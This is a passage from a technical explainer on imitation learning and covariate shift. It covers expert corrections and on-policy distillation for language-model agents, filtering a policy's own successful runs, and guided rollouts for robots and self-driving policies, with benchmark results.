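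In a second run, the method lets the student crash and then labels the states that led up to the crash. Leaving out these labels lowered the success rate on the Bench2Drive benchmark by 5.6 percentage points. Leaving out the data collected with the rescue test lowered it by 7.7 points, more than any other change, although Zhong and colleagues trained only one model for each variant. The full method raised the success rate of the same network from 65.2% to 73.3%.

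Zhong and colleagues also compared the rescue test with simpler triggers on 276 drives that ended in a collision. The rescue test signalled a takeover within the last two seconds in 180 of them. The best alternative, which assumes that every vehicle keeps its current speed, did so in 138 and raised twice as many alarms on drives without a collision. The rescue test missed 56 collisions completely, and its simulations assume that other road users do not react to the car.

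### Measuring drift in language-model agents

Covariate shift also affects language models that work as agents. An agent that fixes a software bug reads files, runs commands and edits code over dozens of turns. Its state is the whole history so far, including its own reasoning, so an early wrong guess about the bug's location stays in its input.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift turn by turn. They used behavioural cloning to train two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on bug-fixing runs by the expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each student and the expert attempted ten problems 50 times. A separate model converted the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, giving similar texts similar values. For each turn, the researchers fitted one bell-shaped (Gaussian)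 distribution to the student's histories and another to the expert's, and compared the two by their *Fréchet distance*, which is zero when both the averages and the spreads match.

The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The distance between random groups of the expert's own runs stayed very low throughout, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the increase. The students had drifted even though they had trained on this same expert.

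The measurement is fairly crude. Each fit used ten histories, which is very few for 4,096 dimensions, and only runs still in progress contribute to the later turns. The distance also includes differences in writing style that may not affect the work. The measurement shows that the inputs moved apart, but it doesn't count how many bugs the students failed to fix as a result.

### Handing a half-finished attempt to the expert

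Lauffer and colleagues' remedy, *on-policy expert corrections*, resembles human-gated DAgger, except that the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The student starts work on a bug. When the expert replaces it, the program rewrites the history in the format the expert expects but does not reveal that another model wrote it. The expert then works until the end. In one run, the student failed to find the faulty code in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, fixed it and tested the fix.

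Because every run reaches an end, the project's software tests can check whether the repair works. Only successful runs enter the training set, which removes many of the states that the expert could not recover from. Runs with long repetitive loops are also removed. Training uses only the expert's turns as labels and keeps the student's turns as input. This matters a great deal for the 32-billion-parameter student. When its own turns were also used as labels, it solved 31.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, hardly more than the 31.2% it solved before training.

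Results with the student's turns excluded were much better:

| Additional training data for the 32-billion-parameter student | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |

The mixture in the third row used about a third less data than the 3,000 expert runs and did better. Lauffer and colleagues also found that the mixture worked better than either kind of data alone. Comparisons with published results are less certain, because a cloned model of the same size had a reported score of 40.2% but reached only 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

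These corrections, like those in human-gated DAgger, lack DAgger's full guarantee. Later handovers let the student reach more states of its own, and they seemed to help slightly. With equal amounts of data, success was 31.0% for handovers in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is only eight problems, so it could easily be due to chance.

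### On-policy distillation

A teacher can also comment on everything the student writes without ever taking over. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It is therefore a policy whose action is the next token and whose state is the text so far, or *prefix*. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a complete answer and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. The usual loss is

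𝔼[log π(x | prefix) − log π_T(x | prefix)], with x and the prefix both written by the student

where π is the student's probability for token x and π_T is the teacher's. This is the *reverse KL divergence*. At each prefix its average is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is log(0.50/0.01), or 3.9. If the student gave it 40% and the teacher gives it 80%, the result is −0.7, and training makes the token more likely.

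*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes three ways to calculate the loss, which can compare the student with the teacher on only the token the student wrote, on the student's few most probable tokens, or on the entire vocabulary. Using only the written token takes little compute, but the teacher then provides no alternatives, so a student that never writes the right token can't learn it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, therefore starts with ordinary cloning of solutions written by another model, so that the student has some chance of writing useful tokens.

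Scoring takes little computation because the teacher can process a finished answer in a single pass. Thinking Machines trained a model with 8 billion parameters to clone 400,000 solutions, after which it scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% by further cloning would take 9 to 30 times as much computation, but this estimate relies on extrapolating to about two million problems. It also quotes results from Qwen3's developers, in which distillation raised a score from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours.

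By 2026, developers were using the method to combine several specialist models into one. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, trained separate teachers for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then trained one student with all three. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.8% to 50.4%, close to the software teacher's 51.2%. Cloning the teachers' recorded answers gave 45.8%. Training on the student's own states made less difference on the other tests. The two methods were about equal on one of the two mathematics tests, and cloning did better on one of the two instruction-following tests. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists in this way and cites earlier uses by DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi.

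Sriraman and colleagues give a theory that explains why querying a noisy teacher can beat cloning it. They also suggest changing the standard distillation loss so that the student generates its practice answers exactly as it will in use, for example by always choosing its most probable token. Standard distillation instead samples these answers from the randomised policy it is training. In their tests with very noisy teachers, the changed loss outperformed the standard one.

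A version of DAgger can outperform on-policy distillation on long tasks. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger turn by turn, with the teacher taking a shrinking share of the turns. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23.4% and 26.2% after on-policy distillation. They argue that a weak student working alone often fails early, which leaves the teacher scoring many attempts that have already gone wrong. Their method also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

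### When the teacher knows more than the student

Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van in one of every ten drives past it. The child is in the teacher's list of road users but not in the student's camera image. The teacher slows down in that one drive and passes at normal speed in the other nine, so the student receives the same image with two different labels. OPTED's loss is a sum of absolute distances, which is smallest at the median label, so the student learns never to slow down. A careful driver who could not see behind the van would slow down every time, but the teacher's labels don't show this behaviour. Collecting more rollouts doesn't help, because they contain the same mixture of labels. DAgger's guarantee still holds, but it is weak here because even the best student has a large error.

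Such hidden information may explain part of the gap between OPTED's teacher and its students. The teacher's plans scored 64.8 in AlpaSim, compared with 41.8 and 37.1 for the students. Da Col and colleagues say the short training and the conversion of the teacher's driving into planned positions may also have contributed.

Zhong and colleagues restrict their expert to road users within the student's field of view. They also discard the states before a crash if the other vehicle was out of view. The restricted expert drives worse, succeeding on 81.8% of Bench2Drive routes compared with 92.3% for the standard one. Yet the student's success rate fell by 2.9 points when they removed the restriction. The effect is small and comes from a single trained model, but it suggests that an expert that drives better does not necessarily provide better labels for the student.

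A teacher's memory can cause the same problem. Da Col and colleagues tried two teachers that remembered earlier moments of a drive, and both had higher scene scores than the teacher without memory that they finally chose. But a teacher placed in the middle of a student's drive has no memory of how it began, and the student could not reproduce decisions that depended on the past. Students of the two teachers with memory had higher scene scores than the student of the chosen teacher, but they drove 1.75 and 2.08 kilometres per infraction, compared with 2.86 for that student.

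### When the teacher is in unfamiliar states

A trained teacher's labels may be wrong when a student's mistakes lead to states outside the teacher's own training distribution. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalises the phrases that lead to the error but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

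*O²PD* (2026) measured this effect on a set of mathematics problems. The teacher solved 85.8% of them on its own and the student 73.8%, but the teacher's accuracy fell as it had to continue from more of the student's solution. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline when the student's attempt was heading for a wrong answer. Some decline is inevitable, because even a perfect teacher has less chance to correct a solution that is nearly finished. These tests therefore do not prove that the teacher's next-token predictions were bad.

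Stronger evidence comes from training results in *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), which trained a capable student only on problems it had been getting wrong. The paper reports that the distillation loss fell during training, meaning the student was becoming more like the teacher, but its accuracy on new mathematics problems fell too. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. After a wrong step, the teacher splits its probability between continuing the faulty argument and turning back to correct it, so part of its score rewards the mistake.

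Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, describe the resulting trade-off for agents. Let d_t be the distribution of histories that the student reaches at turn t, and ρ_t the distribution of histories in training. Ideally, the student would train on d_t with perfect labels. The difference between this ideal loss and the actual training loss is at most

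Σ_t [2B · TV(d_t, ρ_t) + average teacher error on ρ_t]

where B is the largest possible loss and TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Training on the student's own histories makes the first term zero, but it can increase the second. Training on the teacher's histories does the opposite.

One method replays the beginnings of recorded teacher runs, then has the student write only the next action, which the teacher scores. Early turns appear more often in training because the student would probably have reached similar histories by itself. On mathematics problems that required writing code, the method did better than full on-policy distillation when the student was much weaker than the teacher. On search tasks, where the teacher remained reliable, the two did about equally well. Replay was at least four times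 faster per rollout because no tools ran during training.

Other remedies keep the student's states. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses complete answers when the student succeeds but only the early part when it fails. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach correct solutions from prefixes the student wrote. OPTED's teacher gets similar practice when it has to keep driving after a collision.

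## Training a policy on its own actions

Many tasks have no stronger model to label the states a learner reaches, and no person with time to label them. An engineer can still record the learner's rollouts, but the only action recorded for each state is the one the learner chose. Training on these state-action pairs is behavioural cloning with the learner as its own expert.

### Why unfiltered rollouts carry no correction

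Cloning adjusts a policy to raise the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. If the recorded actions are random draws from π itself, the average gradient (the direction of the update) in any state is

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because the gradient of log π is ∇π/π, and the last holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive this for language models in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* and call the unchanged policy a fixed point of such training.

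For example, suppose a car has drifted to the right of its lane, and its policy steers further right with probability p = 0.7 and back to the left with probability 0.3. Each rightward label pushes p up with a strength of 1/p, or 1.43, and each leftward label pushes it down with a strength of 1/(1 − p), or 3.33. Leftward labels push harder but occur less often, so the two effects cancel on average (0.7 × 1.43 = 0.3 × 3.33), as they do in every other state. The rollouts may add thousands of drifted states to the training data, but the labels in each one only repeat what the policy already does.

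If the policy is deterministic, its output equals the recorded action, so the loss is already zero. The rollouts are not useful when mixed with expert demonstrations either. They contribute nothing to the update at first, and once the demonstrations start to change the policy's behaviour in the drifted states, the rollouts' self-labelled actions pull it back towards the old behaviour.

### Random drift and sharpening

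The gradient is zero only on average. In 100 visits to the drifted state, the car might steer right 76 times instead of 70. A policy that fits these labels exactly will steer right with probability 0.76, and nothing in the next round corrects this. The typical shift for a sample of this size is 4.6 percentage points in either direction. An action with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not occurring in 100 visits. If it doesn't occur, a policy that fits the labels exactly will never take it again.

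The result also changes if the labels come from an altered version of the policy. Programs often sample at a low *temperature*, which makes likely actions likelier. They raise each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescale them to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the split of 70 to 30 becomes 84 to 16, and training on those samples teaches the policy the new split. A second round gives 97 to 3. If the program always records the most probable action (the *argmax*), the policy should steer to the right every time after a single round. Both methods strengthen the action that was already most likely, even when it is wrong, as it is in the drifted car.

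A related change can help a great deal, though, when the model's most likely action is usually right. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had a language model with 30 billion parameters write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on these solutions without checking whether they worked. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 percentage points.

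The program altered the model's output probabilities before sampling. At each step it discarded the least likely tokens and typically used a temperature above 1, which evens out the probabilities of the rest. Discarding unlikely tokens removes mistakes in the many places where code allows only one sensible continuation, but keeps several likely tokens where more than one approach would work. Changing only the temperature at which the original model answered could not match this, as its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

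Correct solutions were not the main source of the improvement. When the researchers sampled at a temperature of 2 without discarding anything, about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Training on them still raised the score to 48.1%, provided that the trained model discarded unlikely tokens when it answered the benchmark. The method's sampling rule assumes that very unlikely tokens are mostly mistakes. The method keeps the remaining tokens in the same order of preference, so it cannot correct the policy in states where the policy prefers the wrong action.

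### Keeping only the successful runs

A simple way to add outside information is to check how each run ended and clone only the successes. Let R be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, so that J(π), the policy's average reward, is its success rate. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. Only the former depend on the policy, so the gradient of the run's log-probability is the sum of ∇log π(a_t|s_t) over its steps. This gives

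∇J = Σ P(run) · R · ∇log P(run) = 𝔼[R · Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t)]

where the first sum covers all possible runs. Cloning the successes averages the same sum over steps, but only across successful runs, which make up a fraction J of the total. Its average gradient at the current policy is therefore

𝔼[R · Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t)] / J = ∇J / J

So the first update points in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves this identity and notes that collecting new runs after every update turns the method into REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If the filter accepted every run, R would always be 1 and J would be 1 for every policy, so the gradient would be zero again. All the new information comes from the success signal, which is a single yes or no for a whole run, while an expert in DAgger labels each state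 separately.

In practice, engineers take many training steps on one batch of successes. The later steps no longer follow the policy gradient, because the policy has changed since it produced the data. They lead towards a fixed target instead, which follows from Bayes' rule:

new π(a|s) = π(a|s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the probability of success if the old policy takes action a in state s and then chooses all later actions, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the old policy's choices of a. Actions with a better-than-average chance of success become more likely.

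### Choosing between two actions

Suppose a policy makes a single decision between action A, which succeeds 90% of the time, and action B, which succeeds 30% of the time, and it starts by choosing each equally often. Of 1,000 runs, 500 use A and 450 of those succeed, while 500 use B and 150 succeed. A accounts for 450 of the 600 successes, so a policy that clones them chooses A 75% of the time. Each round of cloning the successful runs triples the ratio of A to B, because A succeeds three times as often.

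| Rounds of filtering | Share of A | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 84% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 89.3% |

Nobody told the policy that A was better. It tried both actions, and the success signal showed how often each one worked.

Progress is much slower when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, they succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. The better action would take 110 rounds to reach a 90% share, although anyone with enough data could compare the two rates and always choose the better action. Russo proves that for a single decision, the relative improvement equals the square of the ratio of Q's standard deviation to its mean. In the first example, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the mean is 0.6, which gives 0.25, matching the rise from 60% to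 75%. It follows that a policy that always takes the same action in a given state cannot improve there, because it has no alternatives to compare. Sharpening a policy therefore reduces how much success filtering can improve it.

With exact probabilities, a round of filtering never lowers the success rate. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeating the update leads to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy already takes. Their proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions and excludes states from which the initial policy has no chance of success. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, but their bound for longer tasks grows faster.

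### What the success filter misses

The exceptions in this theorem matter for covariate shift. If a car always ends up in the ditch once it is a metre off course, no successful run contains that state, and more driving from there produces only more failures. An expert could supply the missing action, but filtering can only keep actions the policy tried. A policy must therefore be fairly good before filtering helps. In one test in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024), a robot needed 250 human demonstrations to fold a sock successfully about 30% of the time.

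The filter also keeps bad actions that happened to work. In the first round of the two-action example, a quarter of the successes used B. Similarly, a driver who cuts a blind corner usually meets nobody, and if the drive ends well, that action enters the training data with the same weight as every other. The policy can then copy it on a drive where another car is coming. Over many runs, such mistakes become rarer among the successes, but a small sample may not show this.

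Filtering a policy's own runs too strictly can make the policy worse. Russo considers 100 actions that earn scores between 0 and 1. One reliably scores about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often score close to 0 or 1. Keeping only runs above a moderately high threshold favours the reliable action. If the threshold is too high, the erratic actions produce more of the runs that pass, so the filter favours them and average performance falls.

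Discarding failures also removes many of the states that made the learner's rollouts worth collecting. If a car drifts badly in 20% of its runs and completes 10% of those and 95% of the others, only 2.6% of the successful runs contain a bad drift. These few are valuable because they show the car recovering, but the training states once again come mainly from well-behaved driving. A failed run may also contain 50 good decisions before the mistake that ends it, and the filter discards those too.

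A practical reason to leave out failures is that a training objective that lowers the probability of failed actions can ruin the model. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the objective can keep falling indefinitely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training on successes alone avoids this, and lists several well-known language-model methods that train this way, including STaR, ReST and ReST-EM.

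All of this assumes that a person or program can recognise success. Mirchandani and colleagues trained a program to judge whether a sock was properly folded, using 200 demonstrations and 700 hand-labelled attempts, but it still misjudged 10 to 20% of test cases. In the two-action example, a judge that mislabels 15% of both successes and failures would raise the share of A to 68% in the first round, compared with 75% for a perfect judge.

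### Self-imitation and RoboCat

Oh and colleagues introduced a softer filter in *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018). Their program stores past decisions and copies only those that turned out better than expected. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) gives the main part of the loss as

−log π(a|s) · max(G − V(s), 0)

where G is the reward the agent went on to collect and V(s) is now the reward it expected from that state. If it expected 5 and collected 8, the action has a weight of 3. If it collected 4, the weight is zero. This judges each decision separately, so a good decision in an otherwise poor run can still count. It does not remove luck, however, because the formula counts lucky outcomes and ignores unlucky ones.

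Self-imitation helped most on tasks where rewards are hard to find, because repeating a rare success brought the agent back to places where it could explore further. But Oh and colleagues alternated it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards, so the agent never relied on copying alone. Copying past successes can also make an agent stop trying new actions too early. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) reports that self-imitation makes language agents' actions less varied, and counters this with an extra reward for exploring and a schedule that balances self-imitation and exploration during training.

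In robotics, *RoboCat* (2023) fine-tuned a general robot model on demonstrations of a new task, let the resulting specialist practise, and retrained the general model with the practice data added. On all four tasks tested, this worked better than giving the general model only the demonstrations. The practice data came from the specialists rather than from the general model, so the zero-gradient argument does not apply, and part of the gain may resemble learning from a stronger teacher.

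Mirchandani and colleagues were less optimistic after studying seven simulated and real tasks, with more than 10,000 real-world test runs and over 100 hours of unattended data collection. Adding a robot's successful runs to its training data improved performance by around 10%. Collecting a few more human demonstrations was often a better use of people's time, partly because unattended practice still took a lot of work. For example, when a robot practised hanging an oven mitt on a hook, the mitt got stuck or fell out of reach about once every 100 attempts, until the researchers tied a string to it so the robot could pull it back.

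### The same robots with and without a filter

Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*. They started with policies that succeeded in 30 to 65% of attempts at six simulated tasks, such as lifting an object or turning a pen in a robot hand. In each of 10 to 20 rounds, each policy made 200 attempts, and the researchers then retrained it on all the data collected so far.

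Cloning every attempt gave the worst results on all six tasks, which is consistent with the zero-gradient argument. Cloning only the successes helped at first but soon levelled off, and collecting more attempts per round made little difference. The best method also learned from failures, using all the data to estimate Q(s, a), the expected reward after each action. During practice, the policy proposed several actions and the program carried out the one with the highest estimate.

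This method still trains the policy by cloning its practice runs, including the failures. However, the program has already picked the most promising actions, so the recorded ones are no longer plain samples from the policy. Each round of cloning can therefore move the policy towards better actions, and the estimates of Q then help it choose among them.

Dong and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to hang a roll of tape on a hook, starting from five demonstrations. After three rounds of 30 attempts, the method with Q-estimates had raised the success rate by 30%, while cloning the policy's successful attempts had brought no improvement. They suggest that the policy had already learned everything in the demonstrations, so its successes contained nothing new. Using Q-estimates to choose among the original policy's proposals, without retraining it, did worst. The robot's own data helped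 only when combined with a signal about which actions were good.

### RECAP

Physical Intelligence's method RECAP also keeps the failures, but changes what the policy learns from them. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a cycle of three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. On some tasks, an operator also steps in to correct mistakes.
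2. A second network learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is finished. Failed attempts count as very long.
3. The program uses these predictions to mark each action as good or bad, and the policy trains on all the actions with the mark as an extra input. When the robot works, the program always sets the mark to "good".

Suppose the network predicts that 100 steps remain and, ten steps later, predicts 85. The robot has made 15 steps of progress in ten, so its action has an *advantage* of +5. If the prediction had risen to 110, the advantage would be −20. RECAP marks the action as good or bad by comparing its advantage with a threshold for each task, and it always marks human corrections as good. The policy can therefore learn from the good part of a failed run without learning to repeat the later mistake.

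Two of the experiments used no human corrections, so they show what practice and success labels can achieve together. In the first, robots folded T-shirts and shorts, with 300 attempts in each of two rounds. The success rate rose above 90% after one round, and the number of items folded correctly per hour rose by 50% over both rounds. In the second, a shirt started in a position from which the original policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The improvement required no new demonstrations, but people still had to judge the attempts and put the shirts back.

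The gains on harder tasks are more difficult to attribute to practice alone, because the models also learned from human corrections and Amin and colleagues do not report how much each contributed. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 in which an operator could intervene. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled after the second. RECAP also more than doubled output for making espresso and folding varied laundry, where the final models again learned from both practice and corrections.

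They tested other ways of using the same T-shirt data. One gave more weight to actions with a high advantage and little to the rest, much like a soft success filter. It reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower robot. A version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also fell far short of RECAP. All of these methods used the success labels, so their different results must come from how each method used the labels.

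### Learning from outcomes without rewards

Many websites give no reliable sign of success. An agent may submit a booking form and never find out that it entered the wrong date. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the learner's own actions in such settings without a reward and without treating those actions as correct.

In each state from a set of expert demonstrations, the model proposes several actions that differ from the expert's, and their program tries them and records what happens next. The researchers use these records in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the model first learns to predict the outcome of each action, such as an error message after an invalid date, and then clones the expert as usual. In *self-reflection*, the model compares the outcomes and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains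 on the explanation followed by the expert's action.

Both methods outperformed plain cloning in all eight environments and with all three models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The gains ranged from 0.6 points for answering questions with a search tool to 18.4 points for WebShop, a simulated online shop. With the largest model, self-reflection raised the success rate in travel planning from 17.2% to 32.2%. Both methods used the same number of training steps as plain cloning, so longer training does not explain the difference.

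Comparisons on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, show where the gain came from:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Expert actions with explanations written without seeing any outcomes | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Learning to prefer the expert's action to the learner's | 53.1% | 82.8% |
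| Implicit world modelling | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| Self-reflection | 58.2% | 85.2% |

Explanations alone made the model worse, possibly because they contained invented facts. Telling it only that the expert's action was better helped somewhat, but this training soon became unstable. The table gives its best result before it collapsed. Adding the observed outcomes helped more. On WebShop, with an eighth of the demonstrations, the new methods outperformed plain cloning trained on all of them.

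This improvement requires no rewards or new human labels, but the learner needs the environment to find out what each of its actions leads to, and the demonstrations to see what the expert did in the same state. Its actions can be compared with the expert's because every trial starts in a state from the demonstrations and lasts for a single action. If an agent makes twenty decisions of its own and reaches a page the expert never opened, there is no recorded expert action to compare with its next one.

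## Correcting the learner's rollouts with recorded demonstrations

If a learner starts from a recorded situation and strays slightly from the expert's path, the recording contains no action for the learner's new state, but it does show where the expert was a moment later. A program can work out which action would take the learner to that position, or use the recording to choose among several actions that the learner proposes. Neither method requires asking the expert again, so a fixed set of demonstrations can be used to correct as many rollouts as a simulator can produce.

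These corrections are guesses, because nobody knows what the expert would have done in the state the learner drifted into. Returning to the recorded path is usually sensible after a small error but can be absurd after a large one. Much of the work on these methods goes into keeping the guesses reasonable.

### Forecasts that return to the recorded series

The idea first appeared in forecasting, in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015), which considered programs that predict a system's next state from its current one. To predict 300 steps ahead, such a program uses each prediction as its next input. It has trained only on pairs of consecutive recorded states, (x_t, x_{t+1}), so from the second step onwards its inputs contain errors that its training data did not. These errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps,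 as they can in continuous control.

Their method, Data as Demonstrator, is DAgger with the recording in the expert's place:

1. Train a model on the recorded pairs.
2. Start from the first state of each recording and let the model forecast the rest, which gives predicted states x̂_1, x̂_2 and so on.
3. Pair each predicted state x̂_t with the recorded state x_{t+1} and add these pairs to the data pool.
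4. Retrain on the whole pool and repeat. At the end, keep the model with the lowest error on validation recordings.

DAgger's guarantee carries over, but it is useful only if a single model can fit all the pooled training data. That may be impossible because the corrections can conflict. If two forecasts reach the same state but their recordings continue differently, the data contains the same input with two different labels.

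In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues tested the method on a toy slot car, measuring its position on the track on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard fitting method produced a linear model with a largest eigenvalue of 1.0122, so some errors grow 38-fold over 300 steps. Data as Demonstrator lowered the eigenvalue to 0.9986, which makes the same errors shrink. The forecast error at 300 steps fell from 0.541 to 0.029. For a second slot-car recording, the standard model was already accurate, and the error fell only from 0.0087 to 0.0079.

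This idea is easiest to apply in forecasting, because the model can output any state and so return to the recorded series in one step. A car that is a metre off the recorded path needs time to return, and the traffic around it may have changed by then.

### Choosing the action closest to the recording

Engineers test self-driving cars in simulated traffic, where a policy controls the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians and should make them behave like real ones. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues set out to improve one such policy, which chooses from 2,048 half-second movements. At a junction, the policy should give a fair probability to turning left, turning right and going straight, because real drivers do all three.

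This variety is a problem for Data as Demonstrator. If the recorded car turned left and the simulated one goes straight, the recorded positions are soon on a different road. Training the simulated car to return to them would teach it to cut across the junction.

The method CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K", keeps the simulated car on the recorded route but lets the policy decide which movements are plausible. In each state s_t, the program makes two choices:

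movement carried out = the a among the policy's K most probable movements that minimises d(f(s_t, a), s^E_{t+1})

label for training = the a among all 2,048 movements that minimises d(f(s_t, a), s^E_{t+1})

Here f(s_t, a) is the state that movement a leads to, s^E_{t+1} is the next recorded state, and d is the average distance between matching corners of the two vehicles' outlines.

For example, suppose K is 3 and the three most probable movements would leave the car 0.4, 0.9 and 6 metres from its recorded position, while a less probable one would leave it 0.1 metres away. The car makes the movement that leaves it 0.4 metres away, and training raises the probability of the one that would have left it 0.1 metres away. The next decision then starts from a position that depends partly on the policy's own probabilities but is close enough to the recording for the next label to make sense.

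K sets how far the rollout may depart from the recording. With K = 1, the car always makes the policy's most probable movement. With K = 2,048, it follows the recording as closely as the available movements allow, and the method becomes ordinary behavioural cloning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one cloned model with different values of K and scored how closely the resulting traffic matched real traffic in 880 scenes. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.7581.

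| K during fine-tuning | Realism score |
|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 0.6361 |
| 5 | 0.7423 |
| 16 | 0.7604 |
| 32 | 0.7616 |
| 40 | 0.7617 |
| 64 | 0.7602 |
| 2,048 (behavioural cloning) | 0.7590 |

Too little guidance did far more harm than too much. Choosing at random among the five most probable movements also did harm (0.6478), even when the program discarded rollouts that ended far from the recording (0.6860). Randomly disturbing the recorded tracks, which ignores what the policy would do, did not improve the model either.

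On the public leaderboard for this task, a model with 7 million parameters scored 0.7702 after CAT-K fine-tuning, beating a model of the same family with 102 million parameters, which scored 0.7614. Zhang and colleagues had raised the small model to 0.7671 with more carefully tuned cloning alone, which was already enough to beat the large one. CAT-K added the remaining 0.0031, which is more than the 0.0023 that separated the original small model from the large one.

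They also trained a policy to drive a single car, where safe driving matters more than realistic variety. CAT-K reduced its collision rate from 5.7% to 4.2% and the rate of leaving the road from 0.53% to 0.35%. Rollouts without guidance reduced collisions almost as much, to 4.3%, but the car left the road more than twice as often as before, in 1.4% of cases.

### Using the guided rollout as its own label

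CAT-K requires a fixed list of movements whose outcomes are known exactly. A policy that drives from camera images typically outputs a plan for the next few seconds, which a controller then follows with some delay. No simple calculation gives the plan that would return the car to the recorded path. *RoaD* ("Rollouts as Demonstrations"; Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) therefore does without separate labels. It guides the policy as it drives, then clones the resulting rollout as if it were a demonstration.

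The guidance has two parts. At each step the policy samples 64 plans, and the simulated car follows the one whose first two seconds lie closest to the recorded drive. If even this plan is more than 3 metres away on average, the program blends it with the recording:

position at step k = (1 − λ_k) × planned position + λ_k × recorded position

The weight λ_k rises from 0 to 1 over the first 30 steps, or three seconds, so the car begins with its own plan and gradually joins the recorded path.

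Cloning unguided samples from a policy leaves it unchanged on average, as the previous section showed, so any correction must come from the guidance. Picking the closest of 64 plans is a filter, like keeping only successful runs, but it is applied to each decision separately and requires no measure of success. The blend does more than filter, because it creates plans the policy did not propose.

Garcia-Cobo and colleagues started with a policy trained on 20,000 hours of human driving. They fine-tuned it in the simulator AlpaSim on 8,251 reconstructed scenes and tested it on 920 unseen ones. Their driving score is the average number of kilometres between incidents, which are collisions or departures from the road.

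| Training | Driving score (km) | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.444 | 5.3% | 28.3% |
| More behavioural cloning on real drives | 0.422 | 6.3% | 27.8% |
| Human drives re-rendered in the simulator | 0.499 | 4.6% | 25.8% |
| RoaD | 0.630 | 2.4% | 21.0% |
| RoaD without the recovery blend | 0.503 | 5.2% | 24.9% |
| RoaD without expert guidance | 0.485 | 5.8% | 25.4% |

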